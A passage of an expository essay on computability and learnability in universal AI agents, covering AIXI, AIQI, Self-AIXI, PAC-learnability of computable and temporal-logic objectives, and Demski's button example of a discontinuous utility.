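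The second obstacle is that some programs in the average print a few observations and then nothing more, as if the world had ended. The original definition counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future without further reward. The second action has the higher value under the original definition. Applying this definition also requires knowing whether a program will keep printing forever, which even a program that may revise its guesses any number of times can't always determine. Leike and Hutter replace the original definition with one that counts every reward when it arrives.

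| Agent's situation | Status of an ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Computable |
| Averages over all programs and counts every reward | Limit computable, but uncomputable for some programming languages |
| Averages over all programs and counts only endless futures | Not even limit computable for some programming languages |

The expected reward is uncomputable because it is averaged over every environment that might be the real one. Planning and an endless future are not the cause, since the first row shows that a program can handle both when the environment is known and the discount is computable.

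Leike and Hutter make two compatible claims about the ε-optimal policies in the middle row. They describe finding one as *undecidable*, which means that no program can always stop with a correct answer, yet their main result is a limit-computable ε-optimal agent. A choice in their proof shows how both can be true. One action gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain program eventually halts, and otherwise the world ends. They give this environment so much weight that the values of the two actions always differ by at least 1/8. An agent that is always within 1/9 of the best possible value must therefore take the second action exactly when the program halts, and no program can determine this for all programs.

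A limit-computable agent can run the program and prefer the first action until it halts, then switch to the second. Its preference changes at most once and always ends up on the right action. But the agent has to act at some point, and if the program is still running then, it takes the first action and cannot tell whether that is a mistake.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision". Leike and Hutter compare it to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped.

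For example, suppose that after a day of computing, programs with a total weight of 3 units have reproduced the agent's history and predict that only action X gives reward. Programs with a weight of 1 unit predict that only Y does, and programs with a weight of 10 units are still running. The current estimates are 0.75 for X and 0.25 for Y. If half of the unfinished weight later goes to programs that predict only Y gives reward, and the rest never finish, the estimates become 0.33 for X and 0.67 for Y. Some programs will finish if the agent waits longer, but others will run forever, and the agent can't tell which.

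### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical agent based on AIXI. It replaces AIXI's search through all futures with Monte Carlo tree search, and AIXI's sum over all programs with *context tree weighting* (CTW). CTW predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it, averaging over many models that look back different distances, up to a fixed maximum. The time per prediction grows only in proportion to that maximum.

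Running MC-AIXI-CTW for longer does not turn it into AIXI, because its models leave out most computable environments. It can learn to predict well if one of its models describes the environment well, but more computing power won't help if none does.

### How AIQI predicts its own return

Like MuZero, AIXI plans with a learned model of its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that doesn't use such a model. Q is the usual symbol for the value of taking a given action in a given situation. AIQI uses its past actions and the rewards that followed to predict the return from each action it could take now.

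Kim and Lee multiply the usual discounted return by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and 1 when every reward is in that range. No agent can wait for infinitely many rewards, so AIQI cuts the sum off after H steps. The omitted part is worth at most γ^H. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing that it stays below 1% of the highest possible total takes 459 steps, and guaranteeing 0.1% takes 688.

The discount determines how far ahead the agent has to look. For an error of 1%, it needs to look 44 steps ahead with γ = 0.9 and 4,603 with γ = 0.999. If the reward at step t instead had a weight of 1/t², an agent at step t would need to look about 99t steps ahead, so the distance would keep growing over time. Kim and Lee extend their results only to other discounts whose weights shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence. Some utilities that depend on an endless future have no adequate cut-off.

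AIQI then rounds the shortened return down to one of M levels. With M = 10, a return of 0.625 becomes 0.6. The rounding error is less than 1/M, and the agent only has to predict which of the M levels will occur.

AIQI also has to wait for rewards to arrive before it can compute a return. At step 13, an agent with H = 3 can't yet compute the return from step 12, which includes the rewards at steps 12, 13 and 14. AIQI therefore inserts a return into its history only every N steps, where N is at least H. If N = 4, the history it uses at step 13 includes the returns from steps 1, 5 and 9. The return from step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, which have all arrived. If those rewards were 1, 0 and 1 and γ is 0.5, the shortened return is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, and AIQI inserts 0.6 after its action at step 9.

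At step 14, AIQI uses a second predictor, whose history includes the returns from steps 2, 6 and 10. It has N predictors and uses them in rotation. Each predictor is a weighted average of many rules for predicting returns, and a rule gains weight when it assigns a high probability to the return that occurs. If two rules start with equal weight, and one assigned the actual return a probability of 0.9 while the other assigned it 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25.

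To choose an action, AIQI predicts the probability of each level of return for every action, then calculates each action's average return. If going left is equally likely to return 0.2 or 0.8, the average for going left is 0.5. If going right is certain to return 0.6, AIQI prefers right. It takes the preferred action with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all the actions. With τ = 0.01 and four actions, it takes each of the other three actions 0.25% of the time.

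AIQI learns from completed, exactly scored outcomes and doesn't bootstrap. AlphaGo's developers trained their value network the same way, but AIQI applies the method to almost any environment. A Go program can play millions of games from the same empty board, while AIQI has only one continuous run, in which a situation may never recur.

### What Kim and Lee prove about AIQI

Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε > 0 and with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value with probability 1. The settings can be demanding. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their formulas require a random action on at most one step in 10,000, at least 10,000 levels of return, a cut-off of 917 steps and 1,307 separate predictors.

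The proof starts with the *one-step gap*, which is how much AIQI could gain by changing only its current action and then behaving as usual. This gap becomes small as AIQI's predictions improve. If it is at most d in every situation, the total gap between AIQI and the best policy is at most d/(1 − γ), for the same reason as in Singh and Yee's bound for learned evaluations. With γ = 0.99, a one-step gap of 0.001 can allow a total gap of up to 0.1.

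This argument depends on accurate predictions even for sequences of actions that AIQI would hardly ever choose, because the best policy might use them. Random exploration gives every sequence some chance of occurring, but that chance can be tiny. With the settings above and four possible actions, the guaranteed probability of any particular sequence of ten actions is only about 10⁻⁴⁶. AIQI might learn much faster than this suggests, but the theorem gives no limit on how long it takes to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

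AIQI also comes within ε of the value AIXI would expect from the same point, according to AIXI's own average over environments. Unlike AIXI, it can guarantee this kind of eventual near-optimality for ε below ¼. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do so. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action only if the information seems worth the reward it might give up, so it may never discover a better way to act. AIQI never stops exploring, so it occasionally takes a bad action.

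### Learning from another agent's history

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is *self-optimizing*, meaning that if some policy could use a history produced by another agent to become optimal, AIXI can too. AIQI can't always do this, because the returns in that history show how well actions worked out for the other agent.

Kim and Lee prove this with an environment in which an agent that presses button 1 at every step of an episode gets a reward of 1 at the end. An agent that starts with button 1 but later presses another gets nothing, and one that starts with any other button gets a small reward, say 0.2, whatever it does next. Suppose that when the earlier agent started with button 1, it kept pressing it to the end only 10% of the time. Its expected reward was therefore 0.1 after starting with button 1 and 0.2 after starting with another button. AIQI learns these values correctly and so starts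 with another button, although pressing button 1 at every step would have earned it a reward of 1.

An agent with a model of the environment could learn from the same history that an unbroken sequence gives a reward of 1, and plan to complete the sequence. AIQI's mistake need not be permanent, because its optimality theorem applies again once it acts for itself and learns from its own returns. But the mistake could be serious if AIQI has to act well from the moment it takes over.

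### The grain of truth

The optimality theorem has one major assumption, which is that the predictors give some initial weight to the rule that correctly predicts AIQI's returns. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because AIQI's returns depend on its actions, which depend on its predictions. The correct rule therefore depends on the predictor that is supposed to include it. Including every computable rule isn't enough, because an average over all of them is generally uncomputable, so behaviour based on that average may be uncomputable too.

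The problem comes from game theory, where each player has to predict opponents who are predicting that player. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A typical question is whether a given program will print α with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

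The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to print α, and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints α half the time, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. The oracle also assigns probabilities to programs that never print anything, so it gives a complete set of predictions for every program it describes.

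Kim and Lee solve this by letting AIQI's predictors include every rule that a program with access to such an oracle can compute to any chosen precision. If the environment can also be computed this way, as every computable environment can, then so can AIQI's own behaviour, and its predictors include the correct rule. The same construction works for several agents. If each AIQI agent has a grain of truth about the others, their policies eventually form an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

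With the oracle, a program can find a probability by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten questions locate it to within about a thousandth, which gives a known bound on the error. No real machine has such an oracle, but one such oracle is limit-computable, so a real program could approximate it, though without a known bound on the current error. A program can therefore do more with some parts of AIQI than with others.

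| Part of AIQI | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|
| Scoring a past return | Compute it exactly or to any chosen precision |
| Predicting returns with the full set of rules | Approach the right probabilities, with no known bound on the error |
| Comparing estimates and exploring | Compute it once the estimates are available |

AIQI thus avoids AIXI's search through futures and its model of the environment, but it still needs an uncomputable average. The completed returns are exact evidence about the past, but they don't determine which of infinitely many prediction rules is reliable for the next action, and that step remains uncomputable.

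### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues had already removed AIXI's search in 2023 with an agent called Self-AIXI. It keeps AIXI's average over environments and adds an average over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It estimates each action's value by assuming that it will act as predicted afterward, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

| Agent | What it predicts | How it evaluates an action |
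|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Observations and rewards | Assumes it will act optimally afterwards |
| Self-AIXI | Observations, rewards and its own actions | Assumes it will act as it predicts |
| AIQI | Its own return | Uses the predicted return directly |

Self-AIXI also needs a grain of truth, because its average over policies must include its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this crucial to the proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the original proof assumed a set of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own without constructing one, and they use a reflective oracle to supply it. The proof also needed a technical condition on how Self-AIXI behaves outside its usual course of action, and they note that nobody had shown that any combination of policies and environments meets it.

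Kim and Lee remove this second condition by adding random exploration to Self-AIXI. Their proof for AIQI then works with few changes. Exploration limits performance here too, since an agent that never stops taking random actions can only come within some ε of the best policy.

### Experiments with a computable AIQI

Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that runs on an ordinary computer. It replaces each of the N predictors with a CTW model, as MC-AIXI-CTW did with AIXI's average over programs. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on a small grid with a goal to reach, a simplified three-card poker game, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The opponent plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise plays at random.

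In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW can learn to predict that the opponent is about to play rock and work out that paper will win. AIQI can learn that playing paper in the same situation has led to high returns, so it can choose paper without predicting the opponent's move.

AIQI collected reward faster than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time in all three environments, over eight runs of each experiment. AIQI saves time because it doesn't run a tree search before each move. But Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally in these environments with far more computation. On the grid, they gave it only 40 simulations per move, fewer than in the original experiments, to keep the running time manageable. AIQI had 100,000 steps of experience and MC-AIXI-CTW only 10,000, so the results are evidence that AIQI uses computing time efficiently, not that it needs less experience.

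The experiments don't test the optimality theorem either. Kim and Lee used cut-offs of 2 to 12 steps and 9 or 13 levels of return, and they set N equal to H, although the proof needs N to be larger. CTW also covers only patterns that depend on a limited number of recent bits. If the return depends on something earlier, this version of AIQI could score every past return correctly and still never learn to predict the next one.

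## The button that must be pressed some day: utility that depends on an endless future

AIQI can score its past returns because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. For some goals, the distant future never becomes negligible. Demski's example is a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if it waits every day, it ends up 20 worse off than if it had pressed the button.

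A history of this world is an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. A program could read the string and print 10 as soon as it finds a 1, but it has no such stopping point if every digit is 0. Suppose a program could compute the utility to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, whose utility is −10, it would have to print a number between −11 and −9 after reading finitely many digits, say the first 500. If the string instead had a 1 right after those 500 zeros, the program would read the same 500 digits and print the same number, but the utility would be 10. The same argument works for any permitted error below 10. If the permitted error is 10, a program can print 0 every time, but that output is useless because it doesn't distinguish histories with a press from the one without.

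More computing power wouldn't help, because the answer depends on days the program hasn't read. With the polynomial equations, the program had the whole equation from the start. The utility is still limit computable, as it was in that case, because a program can print −10 until it finds a press and 10 from then on.

One commenter objected that Demski had chosen an awkward description of the world. The commenter argued that only two outcomes matter, so a single digit could record which one occurs, and the utility would be trivial to compute. Demski replied that the agent can't observe that digit and can only observe, each day, whether it has pressed the button. He also pointed out that putting such a digit at the front of the string creates descriptions that fit no possible world, such as a 1 (for "pressed at some point") followed by nothing but zeros. Demski seems right, since adding the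 digit assumes the answer that the program was supposed to work out.

### Continuity

The same argument shows that for any computable utility and any ε > 0, a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility to within ε. Mathematicians call such a function *continuous*, where two histories count as close when they share a long beginning.

The same length of beginning works for every history. For each ε, there is a number of steps H such that

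|U(w) − U(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ agree on their first H steps.

To see why, suppose there were no limit on how far the program might read before it answers. Then at least one of the two possible first digits begins histories on which the program reads arbitrarily far. We can choose that digit, then choose a second digit in the same way, and so on. These choices produce an endless history on which the program never halts, but a program that computes the utility must halt on every history. The same argument works for any finite number of possibilities at each step.

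A program can find H by trying H = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each value, it runs the utility program on every possible beginning of that length, and it stops when the utility program never needs another digit.

A discontinuous utility is never computable, and the button's utility is discontinuous at the history of endless zeros. Under a continuous utility, a press on day t is worth almost the same as no press at all once t is large enough. A computable utility can therefore penalise an agent for never pressing only if it penalises very late presses almost as much. Continuity does not guarantee computability, since a utility that gives every history the same uncomputable number is continuous.

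### Why computable goals are learnable

An agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn which actions lead to the outcomes it wants. A goal is *PAC-learnable* (short for "probably approximately correct") if an agent can find a near-best policy with high probability from a number of samples that can be fixed in advance. The developer chooses the permitted loss ε and chance of failure δ. The number of samples can depend on ε, δ, the goal, and the number of situations and actions, but not on the probabilities that govern the world, because the agent doesn't know them.

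*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every computable utility is PAC-learnable in worlds that have finitely many situations and actions and let the agent return to the start during training. The proof turns an endless task into one with a fixed number of steps.

1. Compute the H for which the first H steps fix the utility to within ε/3.
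2. Replace the utility with one that reads only those H steps. It scores each beginning as if one arbitrary situation and action then repeated forever, which changes no history's score by more than ε/3.
3. Treat each possible history so far as a separate situation. The reward is 0 until step H, when the agent receives the replacement utility. This step is necessary because the utility may depend on the order of past events, while standard learning algorithms expect a reward that depends only on the current situation.
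4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps, with a permitted loss of ε/3.

The agent loses at most ε/3 because its learning is imperfect. The replacement may also overrate the learned policy by up to ε/3 and underrate the best policy by up to ε/3, so the total loss is at most ε. Yang and colleagues divide ε into halves, but the argument seems to need thirds, which makes no difference to the theorem.

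For an arbitrary computable utility, the theorem guarantees only that some finite number of samples is enough, and that number can be enormous. In a world with five situations and two actions, each step has ten possible combinations. With AIQI's 459-step cut-off for a discount factor of 0.99, the third step of the proof would create about 10⁴⁵⁹ histories. Ordinary discounted rewards don't need this construction because they depend only on the current situation and action, and much faster algorithms exist for them.

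Computability is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Yang and colleagues show this with a utility that gives 0 to one sequence, abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. No program can compute this utility, because any beginning of the special sequence could still continue differently. But an agent with finite memory in a finite world has no chance of producing the sequence, because it would have to count ever higher. Every policy available to such an agent therefore scores 1, so there is nothing to learn. They know of no goal in the literature that works like this, and they conjecture that their condition covers most of the goals already known to be PAC-learnable.

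### "Eventually" and "always"

The button is harder to learn. Yang, Littman and Carbin had already studied goals of this kind in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021). LTL is *linear temporal logic*, a formal language that describes sequences of events using operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". Engineers first used it to specify how computer systems should behave, but it can also describe standard reinforcement learning tasks, such as always keeping a pole upright or eventually getting a car to the top of a hill. A history either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the agent tries to maximize the probability that the formula is satisfied.

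Yang and colleagues prove that such a goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps always decides whether a history satisfies it. "Press the button on each of the first two days" is finitary. "Eventually press the button" and "never press the button" are not. A single press satisfies the "eventually" goal and violates the "never" goal, but after any number of days without a press, both remain undecided because one may still come later.

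For these yes-or-no goals, being finitary is the same as being continuous, because the utility is always 0 or 1 and a beginning that determines it to within ½ determines it exactly. So the exception with the sequence abaabaaab… has no counterpart in temporal logic.

The proof that other goals aren't PAC-learnable uses two worlds that look the same until something rare happens. Suppose an agent has a red button and a blue one. In one world, red starts a machine and blue destroys it. In the other, the colours are reversed. Each press has an effect with probability p. The goal is to start the machine eventually. An agent that keeps pressing the right button succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and an agent that keeps pressing the wrong one always fails.

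If nothing happens during training, the agent has no evidence about which world it is in, and any choice of button is wrong in one of them. Pressing both at random starts the machine only half of the time. The chance that N training presses have no effect is (1 − p)^N, and in that case the agent fails at least half of the time in one of the two worlds. To keep the overall chance of failure below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

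N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| Chance p that a press has an effect | Presses for a 95% chance of seeing an effect | Lower bound on N for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,302 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 2.3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 2.3 billion |

The last column is lower because an agent that has seen nothing can still guess correctly. For any number of presses the developer fixes in advance, some p is too small. If the developer allows three million presses and p is one in a billion, the agent has a 0.3% chance of seeing anything.

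Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms on a pair of worlds like this, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms needed more samples as p fell. A developer who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples will be enough.

Discounted goals avoid the problem because rare events hardly affect their value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p at one in a million, pressing the right button forever has a value of only about 0.0001, because the machine will probably start so late that discounting removes almost all of its value. Pressing the wrong button has a value of 0, so an agent with a permitted loss of 0.01 doesn't need to find out which button is right. Without discounting, the difference between the two policies is 1 for every p above 0, so the agent can't ignore even the rarest effect.

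The impossibility result assumes that nothing is known about the world's probabilities. If an engineer can guarantee that each press has an effect at least one time in a million, a few million presses are enough to find the right button. Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm that returns the best policy it has found within a time limit, along with a bound on how far that policy might be from optimal, though the bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

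### Learning in the limit

A different approach is to convert the goal into a reward and have the agent maximise its long-run average reward per step. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that this conversion is possible for every temporal-logic goal and for a somewhat larger family, the ω-regular goals.

The reward rule needs some memory. Le and colleagues consider a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same long-run average reward as one that drives around forever without visiting, because a single visit doesn't change an endless average. They therefore use a *reward machine*, a rule with a finite number of internal states that record what has happened so far. Here the states are "no visits", "one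 visit" and "more than one", and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step only in the "one visit" state.

The button needs just two states. The machine gives 0 each day until the agent presses the button and 1 on every later day. If the agent presses on day 1,000, its average reward is 0.9 after 10,000 days and 0.999 after a million, and it converges to 1. If the agent never presses, the average is 0. Demski's utility is therefore exactly

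U = 20 × (long-run average reward) − 10.

A rule with one bit of memory thus gives rewards that anyone can compute each day and that capture the uncomputable utility without distorting it. Only the average of these rewards over an endless future is uncomputable. During a long wait, the average so far is 0 whether or not a press is coming.

For more complicated goals, the agent may not know which situations it could stay in forever while still satisfying the goal. The general reward machine therefore records every kind of move the agent has observed, and its size grows exponentially with the number of possible moves.

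To learn from average rewards, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. Stage k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and permits a loss of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities sum to less than 1.65, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the permitted loss is small enough, every successful stage produces a policy that is also best for the long-run average. So with probability 1, all the agent's policies are optimal from some stage onward.

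The theorem doesn't give the number of that stage, which depends on probabilities the agent doesn't know. With the red and blue buttons, the agent might find the right one immediately by luck, or press the wrong one a billion times. It couldn't know that it had made its last mistake. Limit-computable utilities have the same weakness. Le and colleagues acknowledge that no method could provide a finite-time guarantee here, because goals based on average rewards aren't PAC-learnable either.

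### Two newer results

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes more precisely when the mistakes stop for goals of the form "eventually reach one of these situations". Other temporal-logic goals reduce to this form, because an agent can first identify the situations from which it can satisfy the goal with certainty, and then try to reach one of them.

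Their algorithm guesses the smallest nonzero probability in the world, which is the information that would make PAC learning possible. At stage k, it assumes that this probability is at least 1/2^k, and it sets both the permitted loss and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2^k. The assumption is wrong at first but eventually becomes true. The permitted loss also eventually falls below the gap between the best simple policies and the next best (a simple policy always takes the same action in the same situation). From then on, any simple policy within the permitted loss of the best must itself be one of the best.

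For the red and blue buttons with p at one in a million, the guess becomes correct at stage 20, because 1/2²⁰ is about 0.95 in a million. The chance that stage 20 or any later stage fails is at most 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. But only someone who already knows p can tell that the guess becomes correct at stage 20. If p were one in a billion, that would happen at stage 30. The number of presses needed also grows quickly from stage to stage. By the lower bound for the two worlds, stage 20 alone needs at least 13.8 million presses.

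Palasamudram and colleagues describe the 2024 result as convergence in value only, which seems to understate it, since its theorem for average rewards also provides a stage after which every policy is optimal. Their main advance is to explain the waiting time through properties of the world instead of a discount factor unrelated to the goal. Their guarantee is also stronger than that of a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, which allows bad policies to keep appearing forever. They report that the best policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks. Researchers can recognise the best policy on a benchmark because they know how the benchmark works, but an agent in an unfamiliar world lacks that knowledge.

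These methods assume that the agent can practise in a simulator or start again after a mistake. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption for goals that nothing the agent does in a finite time can violate, such as "eventually press the button". The agent learns in a single uninterrupted run, and its policy converges to the best one if the world is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

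A simple reward machine can break this condition even when the world itself meets it. Once the two-state machine has recorded a press, the agent can't return it to "not yet pressed". Kazemi and colleagues design their reward machines to avoid such dead ends. But a world in which the wrong button permanently destroys the machine isn't communicating, whatever the reward rule. Their guarantee therefore applies where every mistake can be undone, which excludes the irreversible mistakes that are most dangerous to an agent with only one life.

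Their method can also handle a second goal. Among the policies that satisfy the first goal, it finds one with the highest average of some other reward. Demski describes a similar problem, a richer version of the button in which each day also has a small reward. The daily rewards never outweigh the button, but if the agent is going to press it anyway, it prefers days with higher rewards.

### Discounts and deadlines

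A developer who wants a computable goal can replace the button's utility with a similar one. One option is to set a deadline, making a press within the first 100 days worth 10 and anything else worth −10. Another is to discount the benefit of pressing, so that a press on day t is worth −10 + 20γᵗ.

| Utility | Press on day 10 | Press on day 1,000 | Never press | Computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
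| Demski's | 10 | 10 | −10 | No |
| Deadline of 100 days | 10 | −10 | −10 | Yes |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 8.09 | −9.999 | −10 | Yes |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 9.80 | −2.65 | −10 | Yes |

Each substitute scores a late enough press as a failure or nearly one. Any computable substitute that gives never pressing the same value Demski does must do this, because computable utilities are continuous.

The preference for early presses can make an agent take risks that the original goal would rule out. Suppose button A is available now but has a 10% chance of jamming permanently, while button B will certainly work but stays locked for 30 days. Demski's utility gives A an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and B a value of 10. With γ = 0.99, the discounted chance of success is 0.9 for A and 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 for B, so the agent chooses A and accepts a 10% chance of never pressing.

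With γ = 0.997, B's figure is 0.91 and the agent correctly waits. But if B stays locked for 300 days, its figure falls to 0.41 and the agent chooses A again. For any discount factor below 1, a long enough delay reverses the choice. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Alur and colleagues that no way of converting such goals into discounted rewards preserves the best policies, or even near-best ones, in every unknown world.

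In a particular world, a discount factor close enough to 1 usually does preserve them. But the developer must know the world's probabilities to work out how close is enough. Kazemi and colleagues also point out that learning becomes slow and often unstable as the discount factor approaches 1. The differences in value between good and bad actions may become too small for a neural network to represent. A developer may therefore have to choose between a goal that the agent can learn reliably and one that is closer to what people want.

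Some versions of temporal logic include discounting implicitly. In one that Yang and colleagues prove to be PAC-learnable, each "eventually" can expire at random. If it expires with probability 0.01 a day, a button press on day t counts with probability 0.99ᵗ, the chance that the goal hasn't expired by then. This is the same as discounting with γ = 0.99, so "eventually" in the formula means something closer to "soon".

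### Does anyone need a discontinuous utility?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Demski's example for a different reason. She finds discontinuous utilities strange and poorly motivated, and points out that they may leave an agent with no best policy.

Suppose pressing the button on day t is worth 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing on day 1 is worth 0.5, on day 2 0.75, and on day 10 about 0.999. Whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would be better, but an agent that always waits for the next day gets nothing. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because every possible day is worth less than 1. This could not happen with a continuous utility, which always has a best policy when the numbers of situations and actions are finite.

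Kosoy would also prefer to study computable utilities first. The theory of rational agents is far from complete even for these utilities, and she is sceptical of generalising before researchers understand the simplest interesting case.

Demski replied that he wants to include every preference a coherent agent could have, so that he doesn't rule out some human preferences by accident. His intuition is that this will eventually help researchers prove that agents can learn what people want, but he admits he has done nothing to test it. When no best policy exists, he would aim to limit the agent's loss instead of requiring perfection. He also thinks nobody can reliably tell whether an agent will procrastinate forever, so people's own judgment has to be the standard. If someone watches the agent wait and wants it to press the button now, the agent is doing the wrong thing and should learn from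 that feedback.

The missing best policy is probably the less serious of the two difficulties with discontinuous utilities. In the example where pressing later is worth more, an agent that presses on day 10 is within 0.001 of anything it could achieve, and it can work this out without any experience. Demski's original button has a best policy, since pressing it today is worth the full 10. The other difficulty is that when pressing can fail, as with the red and blue buttons, a developer may be unable to say in advance how many tries will be enough for an agent to find the best policy. This problem can remain even if the agent settles for slightly less than the best.

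Whether people have such preferences depends on how they feel about the distant future. Someone who wants a species never to become extinct might accept that extinction in a trillion years is almost as good as no extinction, and a continuous utility can represent that. If they think extinction would be equally bad whenever it happened, their utility is discontinuous, and any computable version would misrepresent their view. Plenty of people would say they hold the second view, but their choices may never reveal it, because no one has to choose between histories that differ only after a trillion years. Kosoy's position is reasonable for an agent whose goal the designer chooses, but it is harder to defend for an agent that is supposed to adopt the goals people already have.

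## A payoff that depends on whether a program halts: estimates without a computable utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski thinks an agent can care how an endless history goes without calculating the history's utility. He proposes that the agent estimate the value of *events* instead. An event is anything a statement can describe, such as "it rains today" or "I press the button some day", and it can leave almost everything else about the world open. Demski doesn't assume that complete histories exist, since it may always be possible to add another detail.

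The proposal builds on work by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker in the 1960s. In their theory, an agent gives each event E a probability P(E) and a utility U(E). For any other event A, the numbers have to satisfy

U(E) = [U(E and A) · P(E and A) + U(E and not A) · P(E and not A)] / P(E).

The utility of an event is the average utility of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone walks without an umbrella, made up of a 10% chance of a wet walk and a 30% chance of a dry one. If a wet walk has utility 0 and a dry one 10, the utility of walking without an umbrella is (0 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3) / 0.4 = 7.5.

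In the usual theory, the walker has to start from complete outcomes and work up to this figure. Under the Jeffrey–Bolker rule, the walker can start anywhere. They might give a dry walk a utility of 10 without considering whom they could meet. If they later divide it into a walk where they meet a friend (probability 0.1, utility 12) and one where they don't (probability 0.2, utility 9), the weighted average is still 10. If they instead give the two parts utilities of 12 and 10, the average is 10.67, so they have to change at least one of the numbers.

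The rule has the same weakness as the consistency equation for learned values, since giving every event a utility of 7 satisfies it.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about statements. One commenter on the post said that they consider how likely various consequences are and how good each would be, which is closer to the usual theory. But another tried to observe their own decisions and noticed no separate evaluation step after imagining an action's consequences.

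### A computable estimate for the button

Demski gives the example of an agent whose utility is 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 otherwise. That utility is uncomputable, but the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button, and it can update that probability each day.

Suppose the agent initially gives a press on day t a probability of 2^(−(t+1)), so 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on. These add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 is the probability of never pressing. After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 2^(−(n+1)). The probability of never pressing is then

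(1/2) / (1/2 + 2^(−(n+1))) = 1 / (1 + 2^(−n)).

The estimated utility is 10 minus 20 times this probability.

| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.889 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −9.98 |

These estimates satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day 1, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press that day, worth −3.33. The average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, which matches the first row. An agent with these estimates would press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth −3.33.

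Every number in the table is easy to compute, even though the utility is uncomputable. A computable utility with suitable computable probabilities also gives computable estimates for events, so Demski's approach appears to cover more agents than the usual one, though he acknowledges that he hasn't shown this in detail. The button example also relies on the convenient assumption that the agent already has a probability for never pressing the button.

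### Kosoy's random program

In her review of the post, Kosoy doubts that the estimates an agent needs will often all be computable when its utility is not. She gives an example in which they aren't. At the beginning of time, someone draws a random program by flipping a coin for each bit, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. The button is pressed on round n if the program halts after n steps.

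It is easy to simulate a history of this world. A computer draws a program, runs it one step at a time, and prints 0 for every round until the program halts. But the probability that a press ever happens is the total probability of all the programs that halt:

Ω = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over every program p that halts,

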